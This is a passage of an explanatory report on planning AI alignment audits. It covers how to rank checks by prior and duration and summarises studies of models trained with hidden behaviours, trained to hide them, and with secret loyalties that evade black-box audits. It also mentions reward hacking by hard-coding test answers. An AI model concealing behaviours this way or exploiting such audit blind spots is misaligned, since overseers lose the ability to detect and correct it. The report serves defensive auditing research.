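Still, this search is open-ended only about topics. It counts only refusals, so it can't detect cheating or flattery. Its results also depend on how it defines a refusal. An early version that used simple fixed questions missed cases where the model objected to the style of a request and not its subject. To find other kinds of problem, an auditor needs looser methods, such as free exploration by a person or an investigator agent, and *q* is much harder to estimate for those.

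Suppose that a two-hour session of free exploration has a 0.3 chance of revealing an unnamed problem, if there is one, and that sessions are independent. Four sessions take eight hours, the same as D, and together have a 1 − 0.7⁴ = 0.76 chance. In a 24-hour audit that has already run C, B and A, the four sessions are a better use of the last eight hours than D if

0.76 × *u* > 0.15 × (1 − *u*),

which means *u* must be above about 0.16. With *u* at 0.15, D is slightly better, at 0.13 compared with 0.11. A single session has a higher ratio than D, 0.023 compared with 0.016, but running it first leaves too little time to finish D. The result depends heavily on the 0.3, which is a guess about how easily people will notice something they can't yet describe. But it does suggest that with a plausible reserve, open-ended search can compete for the last third of the audit and not the first.

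### The cost of a wrong prior

Now suppose that the auditor plans C-B-A-D from the original table, but that a better-informed person would have given A 0.15, B 0.15, C 0.10 and D 0.60. The four checks still end at hours 2, 6, 16 and 24, so the true average time to detection is

0.10 × 2 + 0.15 × 6 + 0.15 × 16 + 0.60 × 24 = 17.9 hours.

With the correct priors, the ratio rule gives D-C-B-A. Those checks end at hours 8, 10, 14 and 24, and the average is

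0.60 × 8 + 0.10 × 10 + 0.15 × 14 + 0.15 × 24 = 11.5 hours.

With the wrong priors, the auditor loses 6.4 hours on average, more than a quarter of the audit. The damage is worse with a 12-hour deadline. The auditor would have chosen C and A, expecting a 0.60 chance of success, but the actual chance would have been 0.25. The best choice, D and B, would have had a 0.75 chance.

An auditor can make this mistake by misreading a clean record. Suppose the four suspicions started out equally likely, and audits of a similar earlier model, which would have had the same problem, found nothing. If those audits had a 0.8 chance of revealing A, B or C but only a 0.1 chance of revealing D, then Bayes' rule multiplies the priors for A, B and C by 0.2 and the prior for D by 0.9. After rescaling, D has a probability of 0.60 and the others about 0.13 each. An auditor who lowered all four equally because of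 the clean record would still have D at 0.25 after rescaling.

Smaller errors often waste no time, because the best order changes only when one check's ratio overtakes another's. If D's probability is higher than the auditor thinks, and the other three are proportionally lower, C-B-A-D remains the best order until D's probability reaches about 0.27. Even at 0.30, twice the planned figure, putting A before D wastes only 22 minutes on average. The loss starts at zero when the two ratios are equal and grows as they move apart, so the order hardly matters when two checks are too close to rank easily.

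No result can raise a prior of zero, because Bayes' rule multiplies the prior by how well the results fit the suspicion. If the auditor gives D a zero and the checks on A, B and C are perfect, all three will have failed by hour 16. Every suspicion on the list then has a probability of zero, so the probabilities can't add up to one, which is at least a clear sign that the list was wrong.

With imperfect checks there is no such warning. Every look at D has an index of zero, while another look at A, B or C always has a small positive one, so the auditor repeats those three forever and never checks D. Even a prior of 0.001 for D (with the other three scaled up so that all four sum to 1) delays the first look at D until after 116 hours of other work, using the detection probabilities from the earlier table of repeated looks, so a 24-hour audit would never reach it. A suspicion that the auditor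 takes seriously enough to list probably needs a prior of at least a few hundredths, or someone has to decide openly to leave it out.

### Are such priors too arbitrary to use?

A reasonable objection is that these probabilities come from a few people's impressions, and calculating to one decimal place makes them look like measurements. Two careful teams might give D probabilities of 0.05 and 0.35. Anthropic mostly uses words instead of numbers, such as a "moderately strong prior belief" that its training would not produce a model with coherent misaligned goals.

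The usual reply is that the auditor has to run the checks in some order, and any order implies a judgement about how likely each suspicion is and how long its check takes. For example, starting with A gives the lowest average time only if A is at least 5 times as likely as C, 2.5 times as likely as B and 1.25 times as likely as D. Since the four priors add up to 1, A's prior must be at least 0.42. An auditor who puts A at 0.40 and starts with it because it is the most likely suspicion is contradicting their own estimate. Writing the probabilities down makes it possible to spot this mistake.

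This reply is right, but it shows only that auditors can't avoid judgements, not that any particular judgement is good. People also choose an order for reasons unrelated to the average time, such as when a specialist is available. A better defence is that the order doesn't require probabilities nearly as precise as the stated numbers suggest. It also depends heavily on the checks' durations, which auditors can estimate fairly well. Someone who refuses to state any priors and treats all four suspicions as equally likely gets the shortest-first order, C-B-D-A, which differs from the planned order only in the last two places.

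| Order | Average if the original priors are right | Average if D is 0.60 |
|---|---|---|
| C-B-A-D | 11.9 hours | 17.9 hours |
| C-B-D-A | 13.6 hours | 13.1 hours |
| D-C-B-A | 16.3 hours | 11.5 hours |

The shortest-first order is never the best in this table, but it is within two hours of the best in both columns. An auditor unsure which set of priors to use can also take a weighted average of the two. Moving D ahead of A is worthwhile if the second set's weight is more than about 0.26. Reviewers can discuss whether the weight should be that high more usefully than whether D's probability is exactly 0.15. Results during the audit may also correct a bad guess, if the auditor reorders the remaining checks in response. If someone may have hidden the problem on purpose, however, past frequencies are a much weaker guide, and the auditor may prefer a plan that limits the worst case.

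The sceptic has a stronger case when auditors use the priors for more than planning. The order of checks is the same whether D is 0.10 or 0.25, but a claim such as "this audit had an 85% chance of finding the problem by hour 16" depends on D being 0.15. Auditors who publish such a figure should publish the priors with it, dated before the first check, so that others can later compare them with what turned up.

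## Should the auditor start with behaviour or with the internals?

An auditor should usually start with behavioural checks, as long as a program writes a large and varied set of prompts for them. In published tests, tools that read a model's internal features have helped less on average, though they sometimes led the auditor to a subject that almost never came up through chat alone. One newer internal method, which changes the model so that it describes its own training, has outperformed every behavioural tool on the same benchmark. Nearly all of this evidence comes from models in which researchers planted a known behaviour, so it may not apply to problems that arise by accident.

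### Fifty-six models with planted behaviours

*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) compared 13 sets of auditing tools on 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta, each trained to play a fictional assistant with one of 14 hidden behaviours. One version flatters every user, another favours Russia's interests in policy discussions, and another gives only positive feedback to people who work at Anthropic but treats everyone else normally.

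Each behaviour has four model versions. Two learned it from 3,000 example conversations that demonstrate it, mixed with 3,000 ordinary ones. The other two learned it from 40,000 invented documents that describe it. At this stage, the document-trained models admitted what they had learned on about 51% of test prompts and the others on 9%, according to a blog post by Sheshadri and colleagues. A model that confesses is too easy to audit, so the team trained the models again not to confess. In one method, supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the model imitated answers from which the team had removed the confessions. In the other, called KTO, the model also saw the original confessions as examples of what not to write, which made it harder to audit than SFT did.

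The team also found a fault that nobody had planted. An error in the training data caused some KTO models to keep writing after their own answer and make up the user's next message. The team corrected the data, retrained those models and repeated the experiments, so the paper's figures differ a little from those in the earlier blog post.

The auditor was an agent built on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from 2025. It could always give the target standing instructions, send it messages and hold long conversations. After writing 25,000 tokens (mostly words or parts of words), it had to stop and make ten guesses about the hidden behaviour. Another model judged whether any guess was right. There were 16 runs for each combination of target and tool set, or 11,648 audits in total.

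### What each tool added

Plain chat was the baseline, and the other 12 tool sets each added one tool to it. In prefilling, the agent writes the opening words of the model's answer and the model continues from there. In user sampling, the model writes the user's next message instead of its own reply, which can reveal what sort of user appeared in its training. In text completion, the model continues a piece of raw text with no conversation around it. The agent can do any of these by hand, one prompt at a time, or use a "scaffolded" version, in which a helper model writes 20 or 100 varied prompts and the agent gets all the answers at once.

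Petri, an open-source tool that Anthropic published in 2025, works much like the automated behavioural audit of Mythos Preview. One AI model plays out a short scenario with the target for up to 15 turns, and another scores the transcript. The team ran Petri's 106 standard scenarios three times on each model, then gave the agent the 50 transcripts that scored highest for concerning or bizarre behaviour.

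The five internal tools need access to the activations. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that splits the activations into many features, each of which tends to respond to one recognisable theme. The logit lens decodes activations from partway through the network as if they were the final ones, to show which words the model favours at that point. An activation oracle is a language model trained to describe another model's activations in words. Steering adds a fixed pattern to the activations while the model writes. The team tried one pattern meant to make the model honest and another meant to make it confess.

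| Added to plain chat | Runs that found the behaviour |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 35.5% |
| Prefilling, user sampling or text completion by hand | 34.5–35.0% |
| Petri transcripts | 30.9% |
| Scaffolded prefilling | 51.6% |
| Scaffolded user sampling | 53.2% |
| Scaffolded text completion | 58.0% |
| Honesty steering (internal) | 22.3% |

The 58.0% figure is an average over two kinds of training with very different results. On the document-trained models, scaffolded text completion succeeded in 86.6% of runs after SFT and 82.6% after KTO, so the average for the models trained on conversations must be only about 31%. This is unsurprising, since the document-trained models learned their behaviour from raw text, and text completion has them write more of it.

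The internal tools depend on training even more. The table gives the average effect of adding one of the five to plain chat.

| How the model learned the behaviour | How it learned to keep quiet | Effect of an internal tool |
|---|---|---|
| Documents | SFT | up from 40.2% to 46.9% |
| Conversations | SFT | less than 1 point either way |
| Documents | KTO | down 3.5 points |
| Conversations | KTO | down 3.8 points |

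Each row covers 14 models, so the gains and losses nearly cancel overall. An auditor facing a new model doesn't know which row's models it most resembles, if any. In the last row, success averaged only 22.2% across the tools, and no tool beat plain chat by more than 2.1 points.

### A fixed budget is not a time

None of these figures measures how quickly the agent found the behaviour. A run that identified it after 2,000 tokens counts the same as one that identified it after 24,000. The budget also leaves out the tools' output and the work of preparing them, including the roughly 318 Petri conversations for each model. A run with one right guess and nine wrong ones counts as a success, although a human auditor would still have to test all ten.

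*AuditBench* provides estimates of *q* for a check of a certain size, but the auditor has to supply *t*. For two checks aimed at the same suspicion, the ratio rule then determines how much longer the more successful one can take and still go first. On the models best suited to the internal tools, adding an internal tool raised the success rate by a factor of 46.9/40.2 = 1.17. A check that uses one should therefore run before plain chat only if it takes less than 17% longer, and on a first audit the preparation alone would probably add that much time. Scaffolded text completion could take up to 63% longer than plain chat and still go first.

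In *How to train your model organism* (2026), an agent has 15 turns to find a bias planted in a medical model, and each request for an internal tool's output uses two of them. All three internal tools helped on models with a racial bias, but steering lowered the recovery score by 0.21 on models with an age bias. An auditor who doesn't yet know what the bias is can't tell whether steering will help.

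### When an internal clue changed the search

One of the *AuditBench* behaviours is scepticism about AI regulation, which appears only when the conversation turns to specific legislation. On the document-trained SFT version, the agent found it in 1 of 16 runs with plain chat, 8 with the sparse autoencoder and 14 with activation oracles. The sparse autoencoder's active features related to AI governance, regulation and criticism of government, so the agent asked about AI policy until the model's bias became clear.

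This is the best case for starting with the internals, because the clue made every later question more useful. But scaffolded prefilling and scaffolded text completion each found the behaviour in 15 of 16 runs without access to the internals. The team had also used this model when tuning the tools, so the counts may overstate how well all of them work.

By contrast, none of the internal tools helped with the model that praises Anthropic's researchers. With scaffolded user sampling, the model invented users who said they worked at Anthropic, and the agent then compared how the model treated staff from different AI companies. The agent identified the favouritism in 15 of 16 runs on the document-trained SFT version and 14 of 16 on the version trained on conversations.

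### Why useful evidence often goes to waste

A tool can produce good evidence and still not help the agent. Sheshadri and colleagues give three reasons, one of which is that agents don't use their tools enough. When the agent could run text completions by hand, it never did so in two thirds of runs. With this manual version, it succeeded only about 15% of the time on the document-trained behaviours that it found reliably with the scaffolded version.

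Tools can also distract agents. Agents that read the Petri summaries sent the model about a third as many probes as agents with plain chat, and in half of their runs they used those probes to test ideas taken from Petri, such as self-preservation. Petri's standard scenarios mostly concern high-stakes sabotage, which has little to do with the 14 behaviours. Honesty steering made models admit to faults they did not have, and the agents followed these false leads.

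The remaining difficulty is turning evidence into the right hypothesis. One model cheats on impossible coding problems by hard-coding the test answers. For that model, the sparse autoencoder produced features about the input and output formats of programming contests, which is very close to the answer, but the agents kept asking general questions about puzzles and code. The same can happen with behavioural evidence. Petri's summaries described one model's growing enthusiasm over a conversation, and the agents mistook it for flattery.

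A stronger agent or a human specialist might waste less of this evidence, so the internal tools may be better than their scores. But an auditor planning a real audit needs the *q* of the whole check, including whoever reads the results. Anthropic has reported a similar problem in its tests of interpretability tools. The output usually described both a feature of the prompt and the behaviour that feature was supposed to cause, but almost never the causal link between them, so the reader had to guess the link from thousands of tokens.

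### One run of each tool, or two of the better one?

Petri did worse than plain chat overall, but it was better at finding some behaviours. Plain chat found the model that withholds information to protect animals in 60 of 64 runs, compared with 37 using Petri's transcripts. It found the model that defers to users' mistakes in 17 runs, compared with 41 using Petri's transcripts.

Suppose an auditor knows that a model has one of these two behaviours, considers them equally likely, and has time for two runs. If the runs are independent and cost the same, the chance that at least one succeeds is:

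| Two runs | Animal welfare | Deference | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat twice | 1 − (4/64)² = 0.996 | 1 − (47/64)² = 0.461 | 0.728 |
| Petri twice | 1 − (27/64)² = 0.822 | 1 − (23/64)² = 0.871 | 0.846 |
| One of each | 1 − (4/64)(27/64) = 0.974 | 1 − (47/64)(23/64) = 0.736 | 0.855 |

One run of each tool is best, but it beats two Petri runs by less than a percentage point. The real advantage is probably larger, because every Petri run on a given model used the same 50 saved transcripts, so a second run tends to miss what the first missed. If the second run added nothing, two Petri runs would have only a 0.609 chance of success. The mixed pair's chance can't fall below 0.789, even if the weaker tool for each behaviour succeeds only when the stronger one does.

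Which of the two runs comes first hardly matters here. Petri has a 0.609 chance of success on the first run and chat has 0.602, and chat moves ahead once the animal-welfare behaviour has a prior above 0.51. (The paper picks out these two behaviours because the tools differ so much on them. For most of the other 12, a Petri run would be a weaker second choice.)

### Results since AuditBench

An agent may do better with a tool for inspecting a model's internals only because the tool led it to ask better questions, which someone might have thought of without the tool. In *Pando*, Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) built a benchmark that removes this ambiguity. They trained 720 small models to answer yes or no according to a hidden rule. Each input has ten labelled fields, and the rule uses one to four of them. For example, a model might break a safety policy only when oversight is low, logging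 is off and the risk score is above 70. A third of the models learned to explain their true rule, a third learned to explain a false one, and the rest learned no explanation.

The auditing agent saw ten random inputs and the model's answers to them, sometimes along with one tool's output for the same inputs. It then had to predict the model's answers to new inputs.

| What the agent had | True explanations | No explanations | False explanations |
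|---|---|---|---|
| Ten examples only | 73.0% | 75.0% | 75.0% |
| Examples and the model's own explanations | 81.8% | 76.4% | 73.1% |
| Examples and relevance patching (internal) | 79.4% | 79.7% | 78.7% |
| Examples and sparse autoencoder features (internal) | 72.0% | 74.9% | 74.9% |

Relevance patching, which estimates how much each part of the input contributed to the answer, was the best internal tool in all three groups, but asking the model worked better where it explained itself truthfully. Sparse autoencoders, the logit lens and circuit tracing (which maps the steps between input and output) gave no reliable gain. Zhong and colleagues found that the sparse autoencoder and logit-lens signals mostly reflected what was in the input and hardly showed whether the model used it to decide.

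The most relevant result for a short audit is that, when explanations were absent or false, relevance patching was about 10 points ahead of the examples alone with three examples, but only 4 to 5 points ahead with ten. So internal evidence seems to be most useful when behavioural trials are scarce, as they are when each one is a coding session that lasts for hours. The benchmark probably favours internal tools in one respect, because its agent couldn't choose which inputs to try, whereas an auditor who can choose them can test a guess directly.

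*Introspection Adapters* (2026) matters more for this choice. An introspection adapter is a small addition to a model's weights, trained on other models with known planted behaviours, that gets the model to report what its own fine-tuning taught it. With the same investigator agent, it outperformed every behavioural and internal tool in *AuditBench*. It counts as an internal check, but the auditor only reads ordinary sentences, which may be why it avoids the trouble agents have with raw features. In November, *WaXup* (2026) extended the method by merging pairs of models with planted behaviours to create extra training examples, and tested it on *AuditBench*'s second set of 56 models, which use a smaller base model, Qwen3 14B. It is still unclear whether an adapter trained on planted behaviours also works on a behaviour that nobody planted.

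Ordinary behavioural checks also can't detect some problems. *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (2026) describes models trained to favour a particular person or organisation under certain conditions. Unless the auditor already knew whom the model favoured, five fixed behavioural techniques detected the loyalty in 0% of trials, even when the auditor knew the conditions. Petri couldn't reliably distinguish these models from models without the loyalty training either. In an auditing game described in *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, interpretability tools and a search of the training data were key to finding the model's hidden goal. Starting with behaviour is a good default, but an auditor who uses only behavioural checks can have a *q* of zero without knowing it.

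### Which internal features to inspect first

A sparse autoencoder can produce millions of features, so an internal check has an ordering problem of its own. The usual solution is to give every feature a score, sort them, and inspect the top of the list. When the auditor has the model from before and after some training, an obvious score is how much more active the feature has become:

score of feature *i* = (average activation after training) − (average activation before).

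Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues used this score on GPT-4o in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025). Earlier work had shown that training the model on a narrow set of bad answers, such as insecure code, could make it malicious in general. Wang and colleagues ranked 2.1 million features by how much their activation rose on 44 test prompts, and kept the top 1,000. They then used steering to test whether strengthening each feature made the original model misbehave. Ten features stood out, and weakening any of them also made the models trained on bad answers behave better. The strongest responds to toxic speech by disreputable characters, and several others respond to sarcasm.

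The ten were at positions 10, 31, 55, 89, 249, 269, 274, 340, 401 and 573 on the list. If each steering test took a minute (an invented figure), all 1,000 would take almost 17 hours. The ranking is far from perfect, but an auditor working down the list would reach the strongest feature in 10 minutes and the first four of the ten in an hour and a half.

The ranking relied on prompts already known to bring out the bad behaviour. When Wang and colleagues calculated the score from the training data instead, the toxic feature and three sarcastic ones were still in the top 100. The toxic feature also gave an early warning, rising when only 5% of the training answers were bad and the behavioural score was still zero. Misbehaviour appeared at 25% for health advice and 75% for code. But Wang and colleagues acknowledge that this was a fairly easy audit, because the problem was known, prominent and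 recent. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (2026) later used a similar ranking with a shorter list, taking the 200 largest increases for each subject and choosing among them by hand using their descriptions.

Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, use no feature dictionary. They run the original and fine-tuned models on 10,000 samples of unrelated text and average the difference in activations at each of the first five tokens. They then convert each average into a list of words, ranked by the probability the model assigns them, and examine the top 20. For a model trained on false facts about baking, the list includes words like "culinary". Depending on the model, 20% to 80% of the top 20 words were relevant to the training.

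An agent with these lists, some steered answers and five further prompts identified the general subject of the training in 91% of 33 models, compared with 39% for an agent with 50 prompts and no internal access. This is the largest advantage for internal tools in any of these studies, but part of it comes from how the models were made. When Minder and colleagues mixed the training data with an equal amount of ordinary text, the agents no longer reliably identified even the subject. Broad training of the kind that turns a raw model into a chat assistant left little or no trace. The method therefore suits an audit of a small, specialised update, but probably not an audit of a whole new model.

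If there is no earlier version to compare with, an auditor can use other companies' models as the reference. Wu and Che (2026), in *Reference Feature Atlases for Mechanistic Auditing of Language Models*, trained a shared dictionary of 65,536 features on four open models. To audit a fifth, they measure how much of its activations the shared features can reproduce, then train a second dictionary of 4,096 features on the remainder. They score a feature by comparing its average activation on transcripts that show the suspected behaviour with its average activation on control transcripts.

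Researchers planted three odd goals, including promoting an imaginary dessert brand, in two different models. The planted goal ranked first in all six sets of runs. On one of the models, they also tried the standard alternatives. The best relevant feature ranked 12th on average with an ordinary sparse autoencoder and 9th with a dictionary trained on a pair of models. Suppressing the top six leftover features together stopped the planted behaviour completely. But the score needs transcripts in which the behaviour is already visible, so it is more useful for explaining behaviour an auditor already suspects than for discovering it. A fault shared by all the reference models would also look normal.

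The preparation the atlas saves may matter more to an auditor. Fitting a new model to it took about 53,000 tokens of text and 360 transcripts, while each alternative needed 400 million tokens of new training. In the running example, the trigger check (D) takes six hours to prepare. Including that time, its index is 0.0169, which puts it after the first looks at the other three suspicions. Even if the check were perfect, it would still come after A. If the tools are ready when the audit starts, D takes two hours and its index is 0.15 × 0.9/2 = 0.0675, which puts it first. With a *q* of only 0.5, its index would be 0.0375, behind B and C but well ahead of A. A developer that keeps its internal tools ready for every new model can therefore have good reason to start with the internals, while an outside auditor who has to build the tools first usually doesn't.

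### Behaviours too rare to sample

By the earlier formula for *q*, a behaviour that appears once in *n* trials on average goes unseen in *k* independent trials with probability

(1 − 1/*n*)ᵏ ≈ e^(−*k*/*n*).

To have a 95% chance of seeing a behaviour that appears once in *n* trials, an auditor must run *k* ≈ *n* × ln 20 trials, or about 3*n*. Running only *n* trials gives about a 63% chance. The 2,300 automated sessions in the main assessment of Mythos Preview were enough for a 95% chance of seeing anything that happens at least once in about 770 sessions. The same chance of seeing a behaviour that appears once in 10,000 sessions requires about 30,000 sessions, and for one that appears once in a million it requires about three million.

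Very small failure rates still matter after release. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) points out that with more than a billion people running agents, even a one-in-a-billion failure could happen many times. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026) tests a new model by having it continue samples of real past conversations. It suggests skewing the sample toward risky cases and correcting for the skew afterwards.

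In importance sampling, an auditor draws test inputs from a skewed distribution and then corrects for the skew. Suppose a model misbehaves only when a user mentions a certain company, which happens in 1 of 10,000 conversations, and then only half the time. An auditor who samples at random needs about 60,000 conversations for a 95% chance of seeing the misbehaviour. If every test conversation mentions the company, five are enough. To estimate the rate in ordinary use, the auditor multiplies the observed rate of one half by 1/10,000. In general, if *P* is the ordinary distribution of inputs and *Q* is the skewed one, each sampled input *x* that shows the behaviour counts as *P*(*x*)/*Q*(*x*) of a case.

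An internal clue can help the auditor decide what to skew the tests toward, as the features about AI governance did. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) applies the same kind of skew to a model's answers. It samples them from an unsafe version of the model, which gives harmful answers far more often, and then corrects the count for the skew. This works for kinds of harm that someone has anticipated and trained into the unsafe version.

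Importance sampling fails when nobody can find any input that triggers the behaviour. *Low Probability Estimation in Language Models*, from the nonprofit research group ARC, gives the example of a model that computes SHA-256, a standard scrambling function. Finding an input that produces a chosen output is practically impossible, but the probability of that output is easy to estimate by treating the function as random. ARC hopes to use a model's activations to make similar estimates for dangerous behaviour.

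*Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (2024), the paper behind that post, tests one such method. The method records the activations for ordinary inputs and splits each input's activations into two uncorrelated parts. It then combines every first part with every second part and counts how many combinations would produce the rare output. With 60,000 inputs there are 3.6 billion combinations, so the method can estimate probabilities so small that 60,000 ordinary samples would almost always give an estimate of zero.

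This method beat plain sampling but did worse than importance sampling in tests on models with one to four layers, where the true probabilities ranged from one in 100,000 to one in a billion. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) explains that some error arises because two parts can be uncorrelated without being independent. The tests also covered only single-token outputs, while ARC notes that the behaviours people worry about involve long stretches of writing or action.

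In the running example, the suspicion most like the scrambling function is a backdoor. If its trigger is a pair of words from a vocabulary of 10,000, there are 100 million possible pairs. Testing them all at a thousand per second would take about 28 hours, longer than the whole audit, so an auditor with no hint about the words has to look for the trigger inside the model.

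## How much sooner do ranked and adaptive audits find problems?

In the audit with the ten-hour coding check, an auditor who ran the four checks in random order would take 15.3 hours on average to find the problem. The ratio rule cuts that by about a fifth, to 11.9 hours. The gains in published experiments are larger, and in one case the same number of tests found three and a half times as much. Testers in these experiments choose from dozens or hundreds of tests, which differ far more in what they find. But most of these experiments count failures in systems that fail often, and much of the gain comes after the first failure, once the tester knows where to look.

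### Fifty trials for seventy scenarios

Maji and Ghose Chowdhury (2026), in *Risk-Aware Adaptive Evaluation*, asked how to allocate a limited number of trials when testing an airline's customer-service agent. They used 70 scenarios from τ-bench, a public test in which an AI agent books, changes and cancels flights for a simulated customer. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, played both the agent and the customer. Because the agent can succeed on one run and fail on the next, each scenario had 6 to 17 recorded trials, 824 in all. The agent never failed in 24 of the 70 scenarios.

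Each scenario also had a fixed impact score, which works like the severity *s* in the earlier formulas. A task that requires an irreversible action scores 5. A change to a booking scores 4 if it involves payment or confirmation and 3 if it doesn't. A task that only looks something up scores 1. Each failure adds its scenario's score to the total, and the aim is to get the highest total from a given number of trials.

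Maji and Ghose Chowdhury replayed the recorded trials instead of running new ones. When a policy chose a scenario, it received one of that scenario's recorded results, and it could use each result only once. They did this 30 times with the results in different shuffled orders, and gave every policy the same shuffles. There were six policies:

- Uniform testing goes round the scenarios in a fixed order.
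- Random testing picks any scenario that has trials left.
- The failure-rate rule picks the scenario with the highest share of failures so far, and treats an untried scenario as if it always failed. One time in ten it picks at random.
- The risk ranking does the same, but multiplies the share of failures by the impact score.
- Thompson sampling comes in two versions, one of which also uses a description of each scenario.

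### How Thompson sampling chooses

Thompson sampling, a method from 1933, picks each test partly by chance and gives better odds to the tests that look more promising. For each scenario it keeps a distribution over the possible failure rates. At the start, every rate from 0 to 1 is equally plausible. After *f* failures and *s* successes, the distribution is Beta(1 + *f*, 1 + *s*), which has an average of

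(1 + *f*) / (2 + *f* + *s*)

and gets narrower as results accumulate. (Here *s* counts successes and has nothing to do with severity.) Each trial then takes four steps:

1. Draw one random failure rate from each scenario's distribution.
2. Multiply each rate by the scenario's impact score.
3. Run the scenario with the highest product.
4. Add the result to that scenario's count of failures or successes.

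Suppose there are only two scenarios, with invented results. Looking up a booking has failed in three of four trials, so the distribution for its failure rate is Beta(4, 2), with an average of 0.67. Cancelling a booking has passed its only trial, so its distribution is Beta(1, 2), with an average of 0.33. If failures in both matter equally, a rule that picks the higher average always runs the lookup next. Thompson sampling runs the cancellation with a probability of 1/7, because one pass is weak evidence and cancelling could still have the higher failure rate. If the cancellation passes again, the probability falls to 1/14.

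The impact scores change this a lot. With a score of 5 for the cancellation and 1 for the lookup, the cancellation has a 0.75 chance of getting the next trial after its single pass. The simple risk ranking would instead score the cancellation at zero, because its share of failures is zero, and would return to it only when picking at random or when nothing with a higher score is left.

The second version of Thompson sampling also uses facts that are available before a scenario is run, such as whether it involves a payment. After every trial, it fits a statistical model to all the results so far, predicts a failure rate for every scenario, and gives the prediction the weight of two extra trials. An untried scenario with a predicted failure rate of 0.8 therefore starts with an average of 0.65 instead of 0.5.

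### What the policies found

Maji and Ghose Chowdhury compared each policy with an oracle that has access to every result in advance and picks the trials with the highest scores. The table gives each policy's total as a percentage of the oracle's.

| Policy | 50 trials | 100 trials | 300 trials | 700 trials |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 24.9% | 26.4% | 37.0% | 81.2% |
| Random | 23.9% | 26.3% | 36.5% | 82.4% |
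| Failure rate | 66.5% | 76.0% | 70.4% | 99.9% |
| Risk ranking | 82.1% | 81.3% | 82.5% | 99.9% |
| Thompson sampling | 81.8% | 77.7% | 90.3% | 99.7% |
| Thompson sampling with scenario facts | 86.1% | 79.7% | 90.1% | 99.7% |

With 50 trials, the best policy scored 215 points and uniform testing scored 62. Uniform testing collects about 1.24 points per trial, so it would need roughly 174 trials to match the best policy. It would need about 165 to match 50 trials of the risk ranking. Most of the gain therefore comes from the risk ranking, which anyone could run in a spreadsheet, and Thompson sampling adds only a little more.

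The paper's cost figures imply that uniform testing hit about 22 failures in its 50 trials and the best policy hit about 44. The gain came from hitting twice as many failures and from those failures being, on average, 1.7 times as serious on the impact scale. Uniform testing also spent a third of its trials on scenarios that never fail, compared with 2.8% for the best policy.

The advantage shrinks as the budget grows. The best policy at each budget has 3.5 times the uniform total at 50 trials, 3.1 times at 100, 2.4 times at 300 and 1.2 times at 700. At 700 trials, a policy has used 85% of all the recorded trials, so there is little left to find in any order. Knowing facts about the scenarios made a detectable difference only up to 100 trials. At 300 and 500 trials, both versions of Thompson sampling were well ahead of the risk ranking, which Maji and Ghose Chowdhury attribute to the ranking's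 fixed exploration rate of one in ten. Between 100 and 200 trials, they could not distinguish the risk ranking from the version of Thompson sampling that used scenario facts.

### Why these gains may not carry over to a hidden problem

The study covers one airline test and one old model, and replay assumes that a scenario's results don't depend on when it is run. None of the policies took a trial's cost or length into account. The best one happened to be cheaper, at about 7 cents for 50 trials compared with 10 cents for uniform testing, counting only the simulated customer. An auditor whose checks take from two to ten hours can't assume that the best policy will also happen to pick short ones. The natural fix is to divide the product in step 2 by *t*, as in the ratio rule, but the study didn't test this.

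A more serious difference is that failures were common in this test. More than 40% of uniform trials failed, so a tester working in any order would probably see a failure by the second or third trial. An auditor looking for one hidden problem may see only passes for most of the audit. During that time, if the scenarios have equal impact scores and no useful descriptions, Thompson sampling favours whichever has had the fewest trials, which amounts to testing them in turn. It doesn't help the auditor decide where to look until something has failed, and this auditor is trying to find that first failure. Until then, the order has to come from the priors, the detection probabilities and the time each check takes.

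The score also rises when an audit finds the same fault again. Maji and Ghose Chowdhury note that finding more failures doesn't necessarily mean finding more kinds of failure. If 20 of the 50 trials expose one broken cancellation procedure, the developer has learned about one problem, perhaps with a good estimate of how often it occurs.

Other experiments with adaptive testing don't settle how much the choice of order contributes. In *CART*, Zhang, Lv and colleagues (2026) used Thompson sampling to choose which category of risk to test next. Their system found more failures than a fixed set of prompts on every model where the two were compared. But it also rewrites its prompts based on earlier results, so the gain could come largely from better prompts. The randomness in Thompson sampling may not matter much. In *Sequential Bayesian Evaluation of Large Language Model Behavior* (2025), which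 aimed to estimate a model's behaviour, a greedy rule was slightly more efficient than Thompson sampling, and both beat taking the prompts in turn.

### Ranking cases before any check has run

An auditor with no results yet needs a ranking that works from the first check. Chebolu, Mallick and colleagues (2026) tested several such rankings on a hydraulic rig with 17 sensor channels in *Quantifying and Prioritizing Stealthy Source-Manipulation Threats Against Multi-Source Anomaly Detectors*. One program judges the condition of the equipment from the sensors, and another raises an alarm when the readings are inconsistent with each other. Someone who controls a few sensors may be able to make a worn part look healthy without setting off the alarm. The auditor has to decide which combinations of sensors to check first.

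Chebolu and colleagues score each combination by how much evidence an attack would leave in the alarm system per unit of harm, and check those with the least first. They compared this order with random order and two simpler rankings on 680 cases, 94 of which contained a failure they had confirmed with a working attack. The table gives the median number of failures found.

| Order of checks | First 10 | First 25 | First 50 | First 100 |
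|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0 | 3 | 6 | 13 |
| Distance from the alarm threshold | 2 | 3 | 4 | 13 |
| Influence on the equipment judgement | 4 | 8 | 13 | 16 |
| Evidence left per unit of harm | 4 | 9 | 13 | 15 |

Checking in order of their score found four failures in the first ten checks, while random order found none. The third ranking, which is based only on how strongly the sensors can sway the judgement and leaves out the alarm, did about as well throughout and was one failure ahead after 100 checks. Knowing where a manipulation could do the most harm was therefore enough to decide what to check first. The alarm ranking was behind random order after 50 checks, so a plausible score can also be nearly useless.

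After 100 checks, random order had found almost as many failures as the other orders. The figures are medians over five divisions of the data. If the cases are spread evenly, each division has about 136 cases and 19 failures. A hundred checks would then cover nearly three quarters of the cases, so the gap between the orders had to narrow. About one case in seven contained a failure, which is still a much higher rate than most auditors face.

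### Test orders in ordinary software

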